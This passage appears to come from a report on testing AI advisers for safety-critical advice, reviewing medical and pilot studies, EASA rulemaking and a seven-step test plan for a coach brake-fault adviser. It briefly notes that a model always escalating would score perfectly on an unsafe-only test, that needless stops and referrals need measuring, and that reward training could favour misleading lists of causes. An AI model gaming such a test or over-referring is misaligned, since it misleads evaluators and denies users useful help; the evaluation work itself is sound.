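According to the same report, the paper says it does not estimate clinical risk in systems already in use. Nobody was treated based on these answers, the researchers did not compare them with clinicians' answers to the same cases, and a model that picks from four options may behave differently when it writes freely. The reminder also comes close to naming the right option, since escalating was one of the safe choices. Every case contained an unsafe instruction, so a model that always escalated would have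 scored perfectly. Testing for needless escalation would have required cases where the instruction was safe to follow.

Even so, one sentence in the prompt removed nearly two fifths of the harmful choices. A developer who gets the same reduction by training with a reward should check whether the sentence alone would have achieved it.

### What users do with the advice

All the tests so far grade text. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what people chose to do after talking to a model. The Oxford team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led to their choice. The researchers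 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, usually a web search.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

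The researchers could see where the knowledge was lost, because they had the conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The first loss came from incomplete questions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important information, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. The second loss came when participants chose their final answers. About two thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition, but only about a third of participants put one in their final answer. The models typically offered two or more possibilities, most of them wrong, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking among them.

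Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, predicted this result. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the human test. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, these simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario they were either always right or always wrong. Their results were only weakly related to those of real people for choosing an action, and unrelated for naming conditions. This is a problem for methods that train advisers on simulated patients, because a model can learn to question patients who don't answer as real people do.

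Bean and colleagues ran their study from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. These models may ask better questions and give clearer instructions, but the study's data can't show whether they do. The participants were also acting out a scenario at home for a small fee, without pain or fear. A coach driver with a warning light on has more at stake and less patience, and it is hard to say whether that would make the results better or worse.

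Users can also trust a model too much, and the format of the answer affects how often they do. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians read radiology cases with a model's help. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, physicians who received a list of possible diagnoses followed the model 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who received a standard answer. A reward that favours longer lists of possible causes could make drivers more likely to accept a wrong one.

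Trained professionals often don't follow good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that a model gave after raising a serious alert. They rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these encounters and ignored it in 23.2%. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, but the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.48 to 1.55, so the data fit anything from about half the odds of correct use to about one and a half times the odds.

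### Pilots in the simulator

Transport has studies of this kind, but on a much smaller scale. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 professional pilots who had to decide whether and where to divert a flight. The researchers compared a system that recommends an airport with one that supports the pilot throughout the decision. They were concerned that a finished recommendation leaves out the rest of the pilot's reasoning and can lead pilots to rely on it too much or too little.

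In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots tried a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing in a cockpit simulator. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* lists trust, workload and awareness of the situation among the trial's questions. These matter, but by themselves they don't show that advice is safer, because a pilot can feel well informed and still choose the wrong airport.

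The U.S. Air Force describes a test closer to the Oxford design. At its test pilot school, 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once with an AI assistant and once without. The team wanted to measure decisions as well as workload, and it used a simulator at Stanford to rehearse failures too dangerous for real flight. The results were still pending when FlightGlobal reported on the flights. Unless half the pilots flew with the assistant first, practice could also explain any improvement. Even a perfect result would prove little about rare errors, because 24 flights without a dangerous decision would rule out only error rates above about 12%.

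### What an aviation regulator would ask

An adviser for pilots in Europe would come under rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing. EASA's first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. EASA aims for systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable" (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

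*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on that proposal by September 2026. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan also reports that a June 2026 concept paper extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems, the most automated class. The earlier guidance, on which EASA based the rulemaking, covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them (Levels 1 and 2). A text adviser would normally fall within those two levels.

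That earlier guidance combines an analysis of the system and its purpose with assurance of how developers built it, attention to human factors, and measures against the remaining risk. For an adviser trained with a reward, developers would probably have to state which aircraft and situations it covers, document the reward and training data as well as the test scores, and test it with pilots. They would also have to keep collecting evidence after launch. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI system for detecting other aircraft, which EASA expected to support with continuous safety assessment in service.

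EASA has no authority over coaches, but a coach operator could borrow most of this.

### A test plan for the coach adviser

1. **Define the failures.** Before any training, the safety manager, a brake engineer and a few drivers write down what counts as dangerous: clearing a coach to continue when the manual says to stop, omitting or burying the instruction to stop, or stating a rule that isn't in the manual. They list needless stops and needless referrals separately.

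2. **Build three sets of questions.** The first has 1,000 ordinary questions in the proportions found in control-room records. The second has 3,000 high-risk ones, spread over different faults, vehicles and road conditions, including a light that comes on in a tunnel. The third has 500 that sound alarming but allow the coach to carry on, such as the amber symbol for a worn pad. Some drivers' messages should be vague or misspelt, because real ones will be.

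3. **Run the comparisons.** The operator tests the base model, the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model with the manual, and the version trained with the reward, plus a copy for each part of the reward removed. The versions that search the manual use the same edition, and all versions get the same safety reminder. Each answers every question ten times.

4. **Grade blind.** A program screens all the answers for forbidden instructions and missing citations. For the version the operator hopes to release, experts also read one randomly chosen answer to each high-risk question. At five minutes an answer this takes 250 hours, and the operator can't skip it, because a clean result from the program is only as good as the program.

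5. **Set the release rule in advance.** The experts must find no dangerous answer among the 3,000, which would put the rate on such questions below about 1 in 1,000. If they find one, the developer fixes the fault and repeats the test on new questions. The needless referral rate may not rise by more than, say, two points over the fine-tuned version with the manual. If the version trained with the reward is no better than that one, the operator releases the simpler system.

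6. **Test with drivers.** In a simulator or a parked coach, the operator randomly assigns drivers to the manual alone, the simpler adviser or the reward-trained one. Observers record whether the driver stops, how long it takes, whether he calls control and whether he stops without need. To detect a rise in correct decisions from 80% to 90%, each group needs about 200 drivers. A small operator would have to share the trial with others.

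7. **Keep control of the riskiest answers.** Since 3,000 clean trials can't establish a rate of 1 in 10,000, any answer that clears a coach to continue with a brake light on goes to the control room for confirmation first. The operator logs every conversation, compares the advice with what the workshop later finds, and repeats the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the manual changes.
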